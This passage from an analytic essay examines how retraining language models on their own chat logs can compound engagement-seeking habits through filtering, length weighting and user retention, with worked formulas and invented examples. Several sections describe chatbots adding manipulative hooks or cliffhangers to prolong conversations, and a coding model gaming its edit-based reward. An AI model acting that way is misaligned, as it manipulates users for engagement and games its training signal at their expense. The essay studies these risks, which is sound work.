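
next model = (a × stable signal + b × current model) / (1 + d)

The platform's choices also affect how often each video appears in the data. That makes no difference here as long as every video appears sometimes, because the calculation treats each video separately.

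Retraining stops changing the model when the next model equals the current one, which happens at

fixed point = stable signal × a / (1 + d − b)

Each round multiplies the gap between the model and this fixed point by b/(1 + d).

When a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and d = 0, the model's influence is nine times as strong as the signal's, and the fixed point equals the stable signal. A model that starts at zero covers 1 − 0.9ᵗ of the distance to that point in t rounds.

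| Rounds of retraining | Share of the fixed point reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

Retraining does pick up the weak signal, but slowly. Meta released new versions of its character model about once a month after launch. At that pace, getting 90% of the way to the point where retraining settles would take almost two years.

The formula also shows how much retraining compounds the first round's shift. In this example, the first round moves the model by a tenth of the signal, and the whole process moves it ten times as far. In general, without a penalty, the loop multiplies the first round's shift by 1/(1 − b), so an influence of 0.5 only doubles it. A loop can therefore compound a shift and still settle, provided b is below 1.

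Hardt shows that the same update rule can apply to the logarithm of the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The earlier invented example, in which each round raised the odds of a needless hook by a tenth, is the borderline case where b equals 1. Each round adds the same amount to the log-odds and nothing reduces them, so there is no fixed point, and the share of replies with a hook climbs from 10% toward 100%. If each round kept only nine-tenths of the shift built up so far before adding that amount, the share would level off at about 22%.

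After two rounds of retraining, a company could in principle calculate where its loop will settle. In the worked case, the first three models are at 0, 0.10 and 0.19 times the signal. The second change is nine-tenths of the first, so b is 0.9, and the formula then gives the fixed point. This works only if the signal and the model's influence stay the same from round to round.

#### When the model's influence exceeds 1

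With b = 1.1 and everything else the same, a model that starts at zero reaches 1.6 times the signal after ten rounds, 7.1 times after 22, and 116 times after 50. The formula still gives a fixed point, at minus one times the signal, but retraining moves the model away from it.

Regularization restores convergence if d is greater than b − 1. With a penalty of 0.2, the gap shrinks by about 8% a round, and the fixed point again equals the signal. A penalty of 2.2 shrinks the gap by about two-thirds a round but leaves the final predictions at less than 5% of the signal. The model still ranks the videos in the right order, which may be all a recommendation system needs. Anagnostides and colleagues are warier of this remedy in general, because extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful stable points.

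In Hardt's other remedy, normalization, the platform rescales the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, so that only their relative values matter. If the model and the signal are treated as vectors, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between them by at most b/(a + b). Because this is always below 1, the model turns toward the signal however large b is, unless it starts in exactly the opposite direction. With a = 0.1 and b = 1.1, the tangent is guaranteed to shrink tenfold within 27 rounds. With b = 10, the guarantee takes 232 rounds, which is probably too slow to be useful in a real product.

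The items stay in the right order only if the model has the same influence on each one. Hardt extends the formula to unequal influence by giving each item its own influence b, so without a penalty an item's fixed point is its stable component divided by 1 − b. Suppose one video has a stable component of 1.0 and an influence of 0.5, while another has a stable component of 0.6 and an influence of 0.8. Their predictions settle at 2.0 and 3.0, so the second video ranks higher despite its smaller stable component. Retraining then favors the items that the platform can most easily promote over those that people would watch most without promotion.

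### When a model imitates its own output

Hardt's language-model results apply to supervised fine-tuning rather than to predictions of watch time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, standard training makes these probabilities match the training data exactly. Suppose that a share s of the data comes from the current model and the rest is anchor data, which comes from a fixed source that the deployed model does not influence. Then

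next model = s × current model + (1 − s) × anchor data

If s is 1, the next model is the same as the current one, so a model that ends 10% of its replies with a hook would still do so after any number of rounds. In this idealized setting, pure imitation neither creates nor removes an engagement-seeking habit.

Any constant share of anchor data pulls the model toward the anchor source, because each round multiplies the remaining gap by s. With 10% anchor data, the rate is the same as in the worked case above, and the model closes 65% of the gap in ten rounds and 90% in 22. Suppose the model starts with hooks in 10% of its replies and the anchor source has them in 2%, and treat the choice to add a hook as a single step. The model's share would fall to 4.8% after ten rounds and 2.8% after 22. If the anchor source used hooks more often than the model, the model's share would rise instead.

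Convergence is much slower if a company keeps all its old data, because each new batch of anchor data makes up a smaller share of the pool. Suppose the company starts with a pool as large as one round's additions, and each round adds nine parts model output to one part anchor data. After ten rounds, the model has closed only 19% of the gap, against 65% when the company trains on new data alone. Hardt shows that when old data is kept, the gap shrinks roughly as the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. At that rate, closing 90% of it would take more than ten billion rounds.

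Anchor data helps in the original framework too. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that comes partly from people's responses to the model and partly from sources the model doesn't influence. The factor εβ/γ falls by the same percentage as the share of outside data. A loop with a factor of 1.5 might never settle, but if 40% of the data came from outside, the factor would fall to 0.9 and retraining would converge. If the outside data changes over time, the stable model changes with it, and retraining follows with a lag.

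In practice, imitation changes a model. Hancock and colleagues' chatbot became less accurate when it imitated its own replies, and Meta's model came to use more emojis without being rewarded for them. These results don't contradict the mathematics, because both pipelines differed from Hardt's idealized one in several ways, but a company can't count on imitation to be neutral. Filtering the logs can also make the distribution of the training data differ from the current model's.

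### What the stable signal contains

Hardt is hopeful about the watch-time example, concluding that repeated optimization will eventually settle on quality even if clicks depend 90% on a platform's ranking and only 10% on quality. The mathematics supports only the narrower claim that optimization settles on the stable signal, defined as whatever persists in the recorded outcome regardless of the model. Calling this signal "quality" is an interpretation.

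Watch time has lasting causes other than quality. Some people keep watching a video because they can't easily stop, and this may be as much a property of the video and its viewers as quality is. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) notes that Twitter users presumably want to share and read things that add value to their lives, rather than maximize their time on the site. A record of time spent doesn't distinguish time that added value from time that didn't.

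Suppose people watch a lecture for 8 minutes because it interests them, and a compulsive clip for 10 minutes, 6 of which they regret. These times are the stable signals, with a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty. The platform's first model predicts 12 minutes for the lecture and 6 for the clip. With retraining, the predictions converge to 8 and 10, as Hardt proved they would. The clip overtakes the lecture in the 14th round and stays ahead, which makes the ranking worse for viewers.

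The same reasoning applies to chatbots if the training data records whether users keep using them. In the experiment on farewell messages, people replied out of curiosity when a chatbot hinted that they would miss something. That curiosity doesn't depend on which model writes the hint, so it would be part of the stable signal in any log of whether users wrote back, along with interest in a really useful answer. A longer run of retraining would pick up both more accurately.

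Hardt's platform trains a predictor, whereas a chatbot writes text, so the closest counterpart to the predictor is a reward model like Chai's, which predicted whether users would continue the conversation. The influence b may be small for such a model, because a high score makes the app send a reply more often but doesn't obviously make people respond more strongly once they see it. If b is zero, the reward model reaches its fixed point after a single round. It would then learn the appeal of cliffhangers almost at once, and any compounding would have to come from retraining the chatbot to write more of them.

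These results don't imply that retraining naturally leads to engagement-seeking. If the data records whether a user's code ran, the lasting part has little to do with curiosity. But the theory shows that a slight preference for continued use can have a lasting effect even when most of the data reflects the model's own influence. It also shows that convergence is not evidence of a good endpoint, because successive models can stop changing simply because each one fits the data it produces.

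### Assumptions that chat logs may violate

The theorems are correct for the loops they describe. A company's real loop may differ in several ways, some of which affect only how fast it converges, while others change where it ends up.

- *The same model always produces the same data.* Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a distribution map stateless. Chat users form habits, and a chatbot with memory can change its behavior without retraining, as GPT-4.1 did in the four-week study. A model's logs may therefore depend on which models came before it. Farina and Perdomo's results on mixtures extend to data that depend on the whole history of releases, but Hardt's simple formula for the endpoint doesn't.

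- *Every kind of conversation keeps appearing.* Hardt's results let the model change how common a kind of conversation is, but not eliminate it. People who give up on a chatbot stop producing logs. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe sampling feedback loops, in which a group's share of the training data shrinks over successive rounds until the group may disappear. If people who dislike cliffhangers leave first, the remaining logs will make cliffhangers look more popular than they are.

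- *The stable signal stays the same.* Exam seasons, news events and rival chatbots all change what people write, whatever the company does. Lee and Zrnic's results cover outside changes of this kind, and retraining keeps up if they are slow. It is a more serious problem if the model changes what users want, because the signal then depends on the model after all.

- *Influence adds up in a simple way.* Hardt's formula adds the model's influence to the signal in proportion to its prediction. Users may instead tolerate a few hooks and then quit at the tenth. A sharp response like that could stop a drift early, or it could produce a cycle like the one between 0 and 1.

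- *The company has unlimited data.* With a finite sample, chance errors in one model affect the data for the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, split the error in each round into new sampling error and error inherited from earlier rounds. They tested this in simulations and in a system that learned which language-model responses to sample. Standard margins of error, which count only the current round, could miss the stable point far more often than they should. Consumer chat logs are enormous, so this matters most for rare behavior and small groups of users.

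- *Training finds the best model for each round's data.* The original theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. The loss of a large neural network is not bowl-shaped in its parameters, and developers usually stop training before they reach a minimum. The same logs can then lead to different models, depending on where training starts and when it stops.

- *The company repeats the same procedure.* Meta changed its sampling rules and release checks between versions, and most companies probably do the same. Each change creates a new loop with a different endpoint. With only a handful of rounds between changes, a model may never get close to any of these endpoints, so the direction of the first few steps may matter more than the final destination.

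## Filtering conversations acts as a hidden reward

In Hardt's idealized setting, a model that imitates all of its own replies repeats each habit at the same rate forever. But companies filter their logs before training on them, and a filter can act as an implicit reward that makes a habit more or less common. The second premise, that some training step favors replies that precede longer conversations, could therefore hold without an engagement objective.

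### How a filter changes a model's habits

Suppose many users send a model the same prompt, and a filter keeps each reply with probability k, which may differ from one kind of reply to another. If one kind makes up a share p of all replies, then p × k of all replies are of that kind and pass the filter. Dividing by the total fraction that passes gives that kind's share of the training data. A model that imitates the data exactly ends up with the same share:

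new share = old share × k / average k

Comparing replies that have a needless hook with those that don't removes the average:

new odds of a hook = old odds × (k with a hook / k without one)

The filter's effect on the odds of a hook depends only on the ratio between the share of replies it keeps with a hook and the share it keeps without one. A filter that keeps 55% of replies with a hook and 50% of the others raises those odds by a tenth each round, as in the earlier invented example. A much stricter filter that keeps 1.1% and 1% has the same effect.

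The rule compares replies to the same prompt. Suppose a filter keeps more conversations about programming than about poetry, but keeps all replies to any given prompt at the same rate. Then k cancels out, and an exactly fitted model answers each prompt as before. (Real models generalize between prompts, so a change in the mix of topics can still have some effect.) Long conversations about hard problems therefore teach a model to use hooks only if replies with hooks pass the filter more often than other replies to the same prompts.

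### Why imitating accepted replies is reinforcement learning

Corrêa and colleagues proved that fine-tuning a model only on its accepted outputs is a form of reinforcement learning. Their paper, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, compares it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and let R be the reward. The gradient of log π(y | x) is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that reply more likely. REINFORCE weights each reply's gradient by its reward:

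REINFORCE step = average of R × gradient of log π(y | x)

Suppose R is 1 for accepted replies and 0 for rejected ones. The rejected replies then contribute nothing, so for N replies, of which A are accepted,

REINFORCE step = (1/N) × sum of the gradients for accepted replies

Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted replies uses the same sum:

fine-tuning step = (1/A) × sum of the gradients for accepted replies

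The two steps have the same direction and differ only in size. An engineer who filters logs and fine-tunes on what remains has in effect chosen a reward, whatever the filter was for. Fine-tuning also makes rejected replies less likely, although the model never trains on them, because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1.

The match is exact only while the accepted replies come from the model in training. Corrêa and colleagues also cover the case in which a share λ of them comes from an older model. Fine-tuning then acts like REINFORCE with a reward for each accepted reply proportional to

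(1 − λ) + λ × (probability under the older model / probability under the current model)

Replies that the older model was more likely to give get a larger reward, which pulls the new model back toward the older model's behavior. A company that keeps its old logs would therefore slow any drift, much as Hardt found for anchor data in a growing pool.

One round of filtered imitation is also weaker than a full run of reinforcement learning, which keeps generating new replies and can continue until the reward stops rising. Exact imitation stops changing the model once it matches the accepted replies, so any further change has to come from later rounds.

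### Five generations of planning puzzles

Corrêa and colleagues tested the process on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight language model. They gave it 1,000 planning tasks in each of three domains: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), scheduling robots on Mars (Rovers) and pushing boxes around a grid (Sokoban). A program checked each plan, and the researchers used only valid plans, with the reasoning that led to them, as training data. If several generations solved the same task, they kept the shortest plan and broke ties by choosing the one with less reasoning text.

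The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks each generation solved, averaged over three runs.

| Domain | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 154.0 | 196% |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 205.6 | 401% |
| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 96.6 | 196% |

Each generation started again from the original model and trained on the valid plans of all earlier generations. The gains still built up, so restarting from the same model doesn't prevent compounding if the training data come from recent versions. Because the researchers trained and tested on the same tasks, later generations may have memorized some plans, but a plan could enter the data only after some generation had found it.

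Most of the improvement came from the filter. In Blocksworld, a version trained without the filter solved only 79.3 tasks by the fifth generation, even though it trained on 4,017 examples and the filtered version trained on 356.

The preference for short plans had little visible effect, since plans for the same task showed no clear trend in length across generations. Overall, plans became longer because later generations solved harder tasks. The original model's Blocksworld plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while many in the fifth generation had up to 35. A rule that favors shorter plans for each task can therefore coincide with longer plans overall.

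Corrêa and colleagues warn that when users do the selecting, their choices act as a reward that is hard to understand or control. This reward could work against safety training, and biases in the selection could accumulate over generations. Their experiment supports the general mechanism but doesn't test either danger. It also provides no direct evidence about engagement, since a program did the selecting and the model never held a conversation.

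### What happens if selection continues

A theorem about image generators describes where such a loop ends up. Services such as Midjourney show several pictures for one prompt and let the user pick a favorite, and some of these picks later appear in training sets. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, represent this as a choice among K outputs, in which the probability of picking an output is proportional to eʳ. The number r measures the output's appeal. The next model then imitates the picks exactly. When K is very large, the update becomes

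new share = old share × eʳ / average eʳ

This is the selection rule again, with k proportional to eʳ. If a hook adds 0.1 to a reply's appeal, each round raises the odds of a hook by 10.5% when users choose among a huge number of drafts, but by only about 5% when they choose between two and hooks are still uncommon.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of eʳ rises every round by at least

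(K − 1)/K × variance of eʳ / highest value of eʳ

The guaranteed gain is larger when outputs differ more in appeal, and it is zero only when they are all equally appealing. If the original model has some chance of producing the most appealing outputs, repeated retraining converges to a model that produces only those outputs, in the same relative proportions as the original. Even a slight user preference for or against a hook would therefore eventually eliminate the less appealing of two otherwise identical replies.

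The theorem assumes that r has an upper limit and never changes, that the model fits its data perfectly, and that every training example is a pick. Ferbach and colleagues also studied loops that add anchor data. If picks make up less than 1/K of the training data (a quarter when there are four drafts to choose from), the model stays within a guaranteed distance of the anchor source. The model's average appeal still ends up above the source's, so anchor data limits the effect of selection but doesn't remove it.

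They also tested an image model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favoring images that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the proportions of the classes became increasingly unequal. Engagement-seeking could arise by accident in the same way if a filter for good replies also favored hooks.

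The theorem assumes that users share the same tastes and that those tastes stay fixed, and both assumptions are especially doubtful for chatbot users. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) extends the analysis to varied preferences, under which a model need not converge on one kind of output. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. They proved that a single output then takes over completely if it starts as more than three-quarters of the model's output and users' tastes are already close enough to make it their favorite. A hook in 10% of replies would be well below that three-quarters threshold.

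### What current methods count as success

The theorems apply equally whether a filter favors long or short conversations. Which it favors depends on what developers count as a good reply, and recent methods differ considerably on this.

Some filters favor replies that keep the user talking. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) chose among a chatbot's candidate replies by predicting, for example, whether the user would reply or how long the conversation would continue. Annotators preferred some of the resulting chatbots to the original, including one that aimed for long conversations. But selecting for user replies or conversation length also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because such messages provoked people into answering. Signals that combined length with joy or positive sentiment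 tended to reduce both problems.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. A word such as "thanks" or "continue" in the user's next message counts in the reply's favor, and a word such as "incorrect" or "redo" counts against it. The rule gives some credit for continuing the conversation, but the method reduced user effort in tests with simulated users who had math or coding tasks. The method changes only which stored notes about a user the model sees, so it wouldn't pass a habit on to the next model unless a company trained that model on the resulting conversations.

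Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into levels of satisfaction, which became scores:

| Follow-up message | Score |
|---|---|
| Rejects the reply | 1 |
| Points out an error | 2 |
| Builds on the reply with interest | 3 |
| Expresses thanks or says the problem is solved | 4 |

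A message such as "That's all I need" therefore scores higher than an enthusiastic follow-up question, which works against selecting for longer conversations. The labeling instructions also warn against assuming that users are satisfied just because they continue. However, Peng and colleagues later relabeled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because they were similar to a positive message within two turns. This favors replies in sustained conversations on one topic, though the researchers excluded cases with more than 20 earlier turns. The overall effect on conversation length is unclear.

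Other methods treat a repeated request as a sign of failure, which favors shorter exchanges. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, look for messages in which users try again and explain what they wanted. A model rewrites its earlier reply using this feedback and is trained to prefer the rewrite. If someone asks for more detail, the model learns to include it the first time, so replies may get longer while conversations get shorter. Such messages made up 27% of all user messages in WildChat and 83% of those after the fifth turn. A filter that kept only the longest of these conversations would mostly keep ones in which people were still trying to get what they had asked for.

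Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from follow-ups without sorting or scoring them. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how this changes the probability of each token in the reply it already gave:

training signal = log(probability with the next message) − log(probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. In one example, a user demands a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. After seeing the complaint, the model assigns the explanation a lower probability, so the signal is negative and training discourages the explanation. Follow-ups on unrelated topics give a signal that is close to zero or occasionally slightly positive.

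This method should discourage some hooks. If a reply holds back one of five tips and the user asks for it, a model shown that request would probably have included the tip. But a message such as "Yes, please" might encourage hooks, because it makes most sense after an offer and could make the offer look more probable in hindsight. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test either case. Training on 14,000 conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on a test of following instructions from 83.9 to 85.0, but they didn't measure how long people would talk to the new model. They caution that users' messages could reward misleading or unsafe behavior.

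Users' edits give a more direct record of what people wanted. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud left in place after accepting, changing or ignoring its suggestions. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The model's share of all the code written also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the higher acceptance rate didn't come from offering only easy suggestions.

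This approach favors shorter exchanges because a suggestion that matches the final code leaves nothing to correct. For every ten ordinary examples, Dong and colleagues also included one that taught the model to suggest nothing. With too many of these, the model became reluctant to make suggestions. The mix of examples thus affected how often the model interrupted people, much as one would expect from the selection rule.

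*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes three ways to train a model on users' edits: imitating the edited text, learning to prefer it to the original, or basing the reward on the amount of editing. All three favor replies that need little correction. But rewards based on edits can also lengthen conversations by accident. In Cursor's *Real Time RL for Composer*, a coding model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write.

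### Users who leave without replying

Any method that learns only from follow-up messages misses people who got what they needed and left. Kleine Buening and colleagues dropped about 6,000 of 20,000 conversations from one dataset because those had no follow-up. Leaving out a reply can bias a reward model, even though it isn't the same as marking the reply as bad. If satisfied users tend to leave after a complete answer, complaints will be overrepresented in the follow-ups.

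Suppose 100 people get a complete answer and 100 others get a cliffhanger.

| Reply | Leave silently | Complain | Respond with thanks or interest | Positive share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 80 | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| Cliffhanger | 30 | 20 | 50 | 71% |

A reward model trained on these invented follow-ups would score the cliffhanger higher, even though it drew more complaints. Actions such as copying a reply are also imperfect measures of whether users liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that users copy a reply only if they both like it and act on it, so a user who doesn't copy a reply may still have liked it.

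The bias also depends on how developers label curiosity. If the 50 people who responded to the cliffhanger only asked for the missing part, their messages would probably count as neutral under Peng and colleagues' instructions. Excluding those messages would reduce the cliffhanger's positive share from 71% to zero, and the reward model would learn to give it a low score.

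## When longer conversations carry more weight in training

Even if a company trains its next model to imitate every reply in its logs, without filtering, long conversations supply more examples than short ones. The extra examples don't necessarily change what the model learns, although they seem to favor keeping people talking.

### Why extra turns can be harmless

Suppose a model answers the same opening prompt in 100 conversations and ends ten of its first replies with a needless hook. The conversations that start with a hook contain six model replies each, and the others contain four. Conversations with a hook then supply 50 of the 320 later replies, or 15.6%, although they are only 10% of all conversations. But they still supply only 10 of the 100 first replies, so a model that learns from these logs how to answer the opening prompt will still add a hook 10% of the time.

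Hardt gives the general reason. Imitation training minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the data, using the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a context is all the text before a token, the average splits into one term per context:

cross-entropy = sum over contexts of (frequency of the context) × (average −log probability of the next token there)

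Each term is lowest when the model's probabilities in that context match the data. A context's frequency scales its term but doesn't change which probabilities minimize it. A model that can fit every context exactly therefore learns the same behavior from any mix of contexts, as long as every context still appears.

This is a sound objection to the idea that long conversations change a model merely by being long, but it holds only if training weights all replies in the same context equally, the model fits each context separately, and the model learns from its own replies rather than from users' reactions. Any of these conditions can fail in real training.

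### Weighting replies by what came after them

The filter in the earlier invented example dropped conversations with fewer than three user messages, so a reply's weight depended on what came after it. Real projects also set a minimum length. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) dropped conversations of fewer than five turns because they gave too little context to test a model's memory of a dialogue. It also dropped those of more than 100 turns. About 200,000 of 301,822 synthetic conversations remained.

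Setting a minimum length can also improve a model. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on records of another model doing programming and other computer tasks. When they kept only records with at least five turns, the trained model solved an average of 19.9% of tasks across three benchmarks. It solved 18.4% when they instead removed records of attempts that ran out of time, and 17.1% when they removed the records of helper agents. The advantage of longer records persisted when they matched the number of training tokens. But each turn in these records is a step in a task, and there is no user who might stay or leave.

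In consumer chats, a higher minimum length would select more strongly for hooks. Suppose users have the same chance of leaving after every turn, and hooks raise the average conversation from four turns to six. Then 48% of conversations with hooks reach five turns, compared with 32% of those without. By the selection rule, a five-turn minimum multiplies the odds of a hook by about 1.5 each round. A ten-turn minimum multiplies them by 2.6, because the relative difference between the two groups grows with conversation length.

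A five-turn minimum selects only among replies in the first four turns, because a conversation that reaches its fifth turn passes the filter regardless of what the model writes next. The rule therefore favors hooks near the start of a conversation, when many users have just one question.

The formula for averaging the training loss can also make a reply's weight depend on its length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about reinforcement learning, compares two common formulas. Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives longer sequences more influence, while averaging within each sequence and then across sequences gives them all equal influence. With everything else equal, changing this one line of code can determine whether a model learns to write concisely or to ramble.

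That warning is about wordiness, but the same choice arises when a sequence is a whole conversation. For plain imitation, averaging over all replies is neutral because it gives each reply the same weight. Averaging within each conversation first looks fairer but is biased, since an opening reply gets a weight of one-sixth if the conversation lasts six turns and one-quarter if it lasts four. The hook's share in the example above would fall from 10% to 6.9% in one round. An engineer could unintentionally push a model away from prolonging conversations as easily as toward it.

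### An illustrative example of length weighting

The following numbers are invented. Hooks start in 10% of replies, and a reply with a hook leads to six turns on average, while any other reply to the same prompt leads to four. The company weights each reply by the number of turns it led to, and the next model imitates the weighted data exactly. Each round then multiplies the odds of a hook by 6/4, or 1.5:

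new share = 6 × old share / (6 × old share + 4 × (1 − old share))

In the first round, this gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 3.6), or 14.3%. The table also covers cases where a tenth or half of the weighted training data is anchor data with hooks in 10% of its replies.

| Rounds of retraining | No anchor data | One-tenth anchor data | Half anchor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 13.9% | 12.1% |
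| 5 | 45.8% | 36.0% | 15.6% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 61.5% | 16.2% |
| Settles at | 100% | 73.7% | 16.3% |

The endpoints differ so much because there is a threshold between them. While hooks are rare, length weighting multiplies their share by almost 1.5 each round, but this applies only to the part of the data that comes from logs. With one-tenth anchor data, the combined factor is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so even a rare habit grows. With half anchor data, the factor is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The loop then loses hooks each round, and the anchor data replaces them. The factor equals 1 when

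anchor share = 1 − 1/(length ratio) = 1 − 1/1.5 = one-third

The endpoint depends mostly on how much hooks lengthen conversations when the anchor share is below the threshold, and mostly on how common hooks are in the anchor data when it is above. If only 1% of anchor replies had hooks, the model would settle at 70.4% with one-tenth anchor data and at 1.9% with half. The change is steep but not sudden. In the original example, the model would settle at 27.5% with the anchor share exactly at the one-third threshold.

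The threshold is lower if hooks have a smaller effect on conversation length. Anchor data would need to make up only 9% of the total if hooks led to 4.4 turns instead of six, but half if they led to eight. The correlation that Moore and colleagues found for romantic messages can't be used in the formula, which requires a causal ratio.

The example probably overstates how fast a real loop would run. It assumes that hooks remain equally effective when most replies have one, but people may learn to ignore them. Weighting by the length of the whole conversation would also have less effect on later replies. A hook in the tenth reply that extends a conversation from 12 turns to 14 raises that reply's weight by only a sixth.

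Weighting by conversation length would favor other behaviors besides hooks. In the human conversations analyzed in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), a third of user messages only repeated information the user had already given. Some of that repetition may come from replies that missed the point. Such replies would prolong a conversation until the user gave up, so a company that uses this weighting could train its model to misunderstand people.

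### Habits that spread from late turns to early ones

A real model uses the same parameters in every context, so training on late turns can change how it answers an opening prompt. *TurnWise* (2026) reports a small effect of this kind in Olmo 3 7B, an open model. Adding 10,000 multi-turn conversations to one stage of its training raised its score on a multi-turn test from 37.4 to 39.1 and its score on a single-prompt test from 42.8 to 43.8. This evidence is indirect because the tests measured the quality of replies rather than hooks, and some of the gain may have come from having more data.

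Common shortcuts make it harder for a model to tell early turns from late ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, cut long histories to their last five messages, so a model trained on them can distinguish the 10th turn from the 40th only by what those messages contain. Their method doesn't train the model to imitate the logged replies, but the same cut would make early and late contexts harder to distinguish in a method that did.

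Suppose hooks end 5% of early replies and 20% of late ones, and a model can't tell early replies from late ones. If half the training replies are late, the retrained model uses hooks in 12.5% of its replies, early or late. If longer conversations raise the late share to 60%, the rate rises to 14%. The rate in early replies has then more than doubled from 5%, even though the company weighted every reply equally.

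This kind of averaging can't raise the hook rate above 20%, the highest rate in any context. Once early and late replies have the same rate, adding more late replies doesn't change it. Shared parameters can therefore spread a habit, but a sustained increase needs something else, such as length weighting. A minimum-turns rule could cause such an increase by making hooks more common in the first four turns. Shared parameters would then make them more common in later turns too.

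The spread can also reduce engagement-seeking if late replies show less of it. In the four-week study by Chu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions in later sessions. A model that learned that style from the logs would ask fewer questions from the start.

### When the users who stay shape the next model

A model's habit can also affect the next round's data by changing who keeps using the product. This change in users wouldn't alter an exact imitator, since it only changes the mix of contexts. But it matters if the model has to compromise between groups of users or learns from reactions that differ between them.

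Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied the first case. In their model of retention, each group of users changes from one round to the next as follows:

next number of users = current number × share who stay + new arrivals

The share of each group that stays falls as the model's error for that group rises. The company retrains on everyone's data to minimize the average error, so a larger group has more influence on the next model.

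One of their examples has two groups, with true values of −1 and +1, and a model that must predict the same number for everybody. A prediction of 0 gives each group a squared error of 1, so the retention formula, e to the power of minus the error, keeps 37% of each group's users every round. But this balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction shifts toward it, its error falls, and more of its users stay. The formula implies that a small surplus grows by about 10% a round.

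Hashimoto and colleagues derived a general condition for this instability. A balanced state is unstable if the groups' errors are sensitive enough to shifts in the mix of users. The sensitivity required is higher when those errors have less effect on who stays. In the example, the sensitivity is 4 and the limit is about 3.4, so the balanced state is unstable.

They also simulated a classifier that began with high accuracy for two groups of equal size. Each group gained 1,000 users a round, and the share of users who stayed was proportional to the classifier's accuracy for their group. A group with perfect accuracy therefore keeps growing by 1,000 users a round, while a group with 50% accuracy levels off at 2,000. Chance made one group slightly smaller, and retraining then favored the larger one. In most runs, accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

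Three hundred rounds is far more than any chatbot has gone through. But the groups here started out equal, and a group that is already small or badly served could lose influence much sooner.

Hashimoto and colleagues then had 1,000 crowdworkers test ten versions of an autocomplete system, each trained on a different mix of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated retraining. Compared with minimizing average error, giving extra weight to examples with high error raised the smaller group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85.

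The study used real feedback from workers in a simulated loop. The workers said whether they would keep using the system, which is different from coming back to it, and they typed tweets from a group they didn't necessarily belong to. The study still shows how ordinary training can amplify a difference in retention without rewarding retention.

For chatbots, learning from reactions is probably the more important case. Suppose 1,000 people who enjoy hooks and 1,000 who dislike them join each round, and 90% of the first group and 80% of the second stay. By the same formula, the groups level off at 10,000 and 5,000. If 60% of people who enjoy hooks give them a thumbs up and 30% of people who dislike them do, overall approval of hooks rises from 45% when the groups are equal to 50% when they level off. An ordinary reply that gets 48% from both groups would rate higher than the hook at first and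 lower later, although nobody's taste has changed. These figures are also invented and assume that everyone rates equally often. If the people who stay also chat more, the shift would be larger.

### The experiment that would isolate length weighting

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of length weighting in a language model that a company deploys to users and retrains over several rounds. Raoof and colleagues isolated the effect of a minimum-turns rule, but their experiment did not involve users. *Broaden your SCOPE!* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) mentions longer conversations as a commercial goal, but its method selects replies by predicting how a conversation would continue and leaves the model unchanged.

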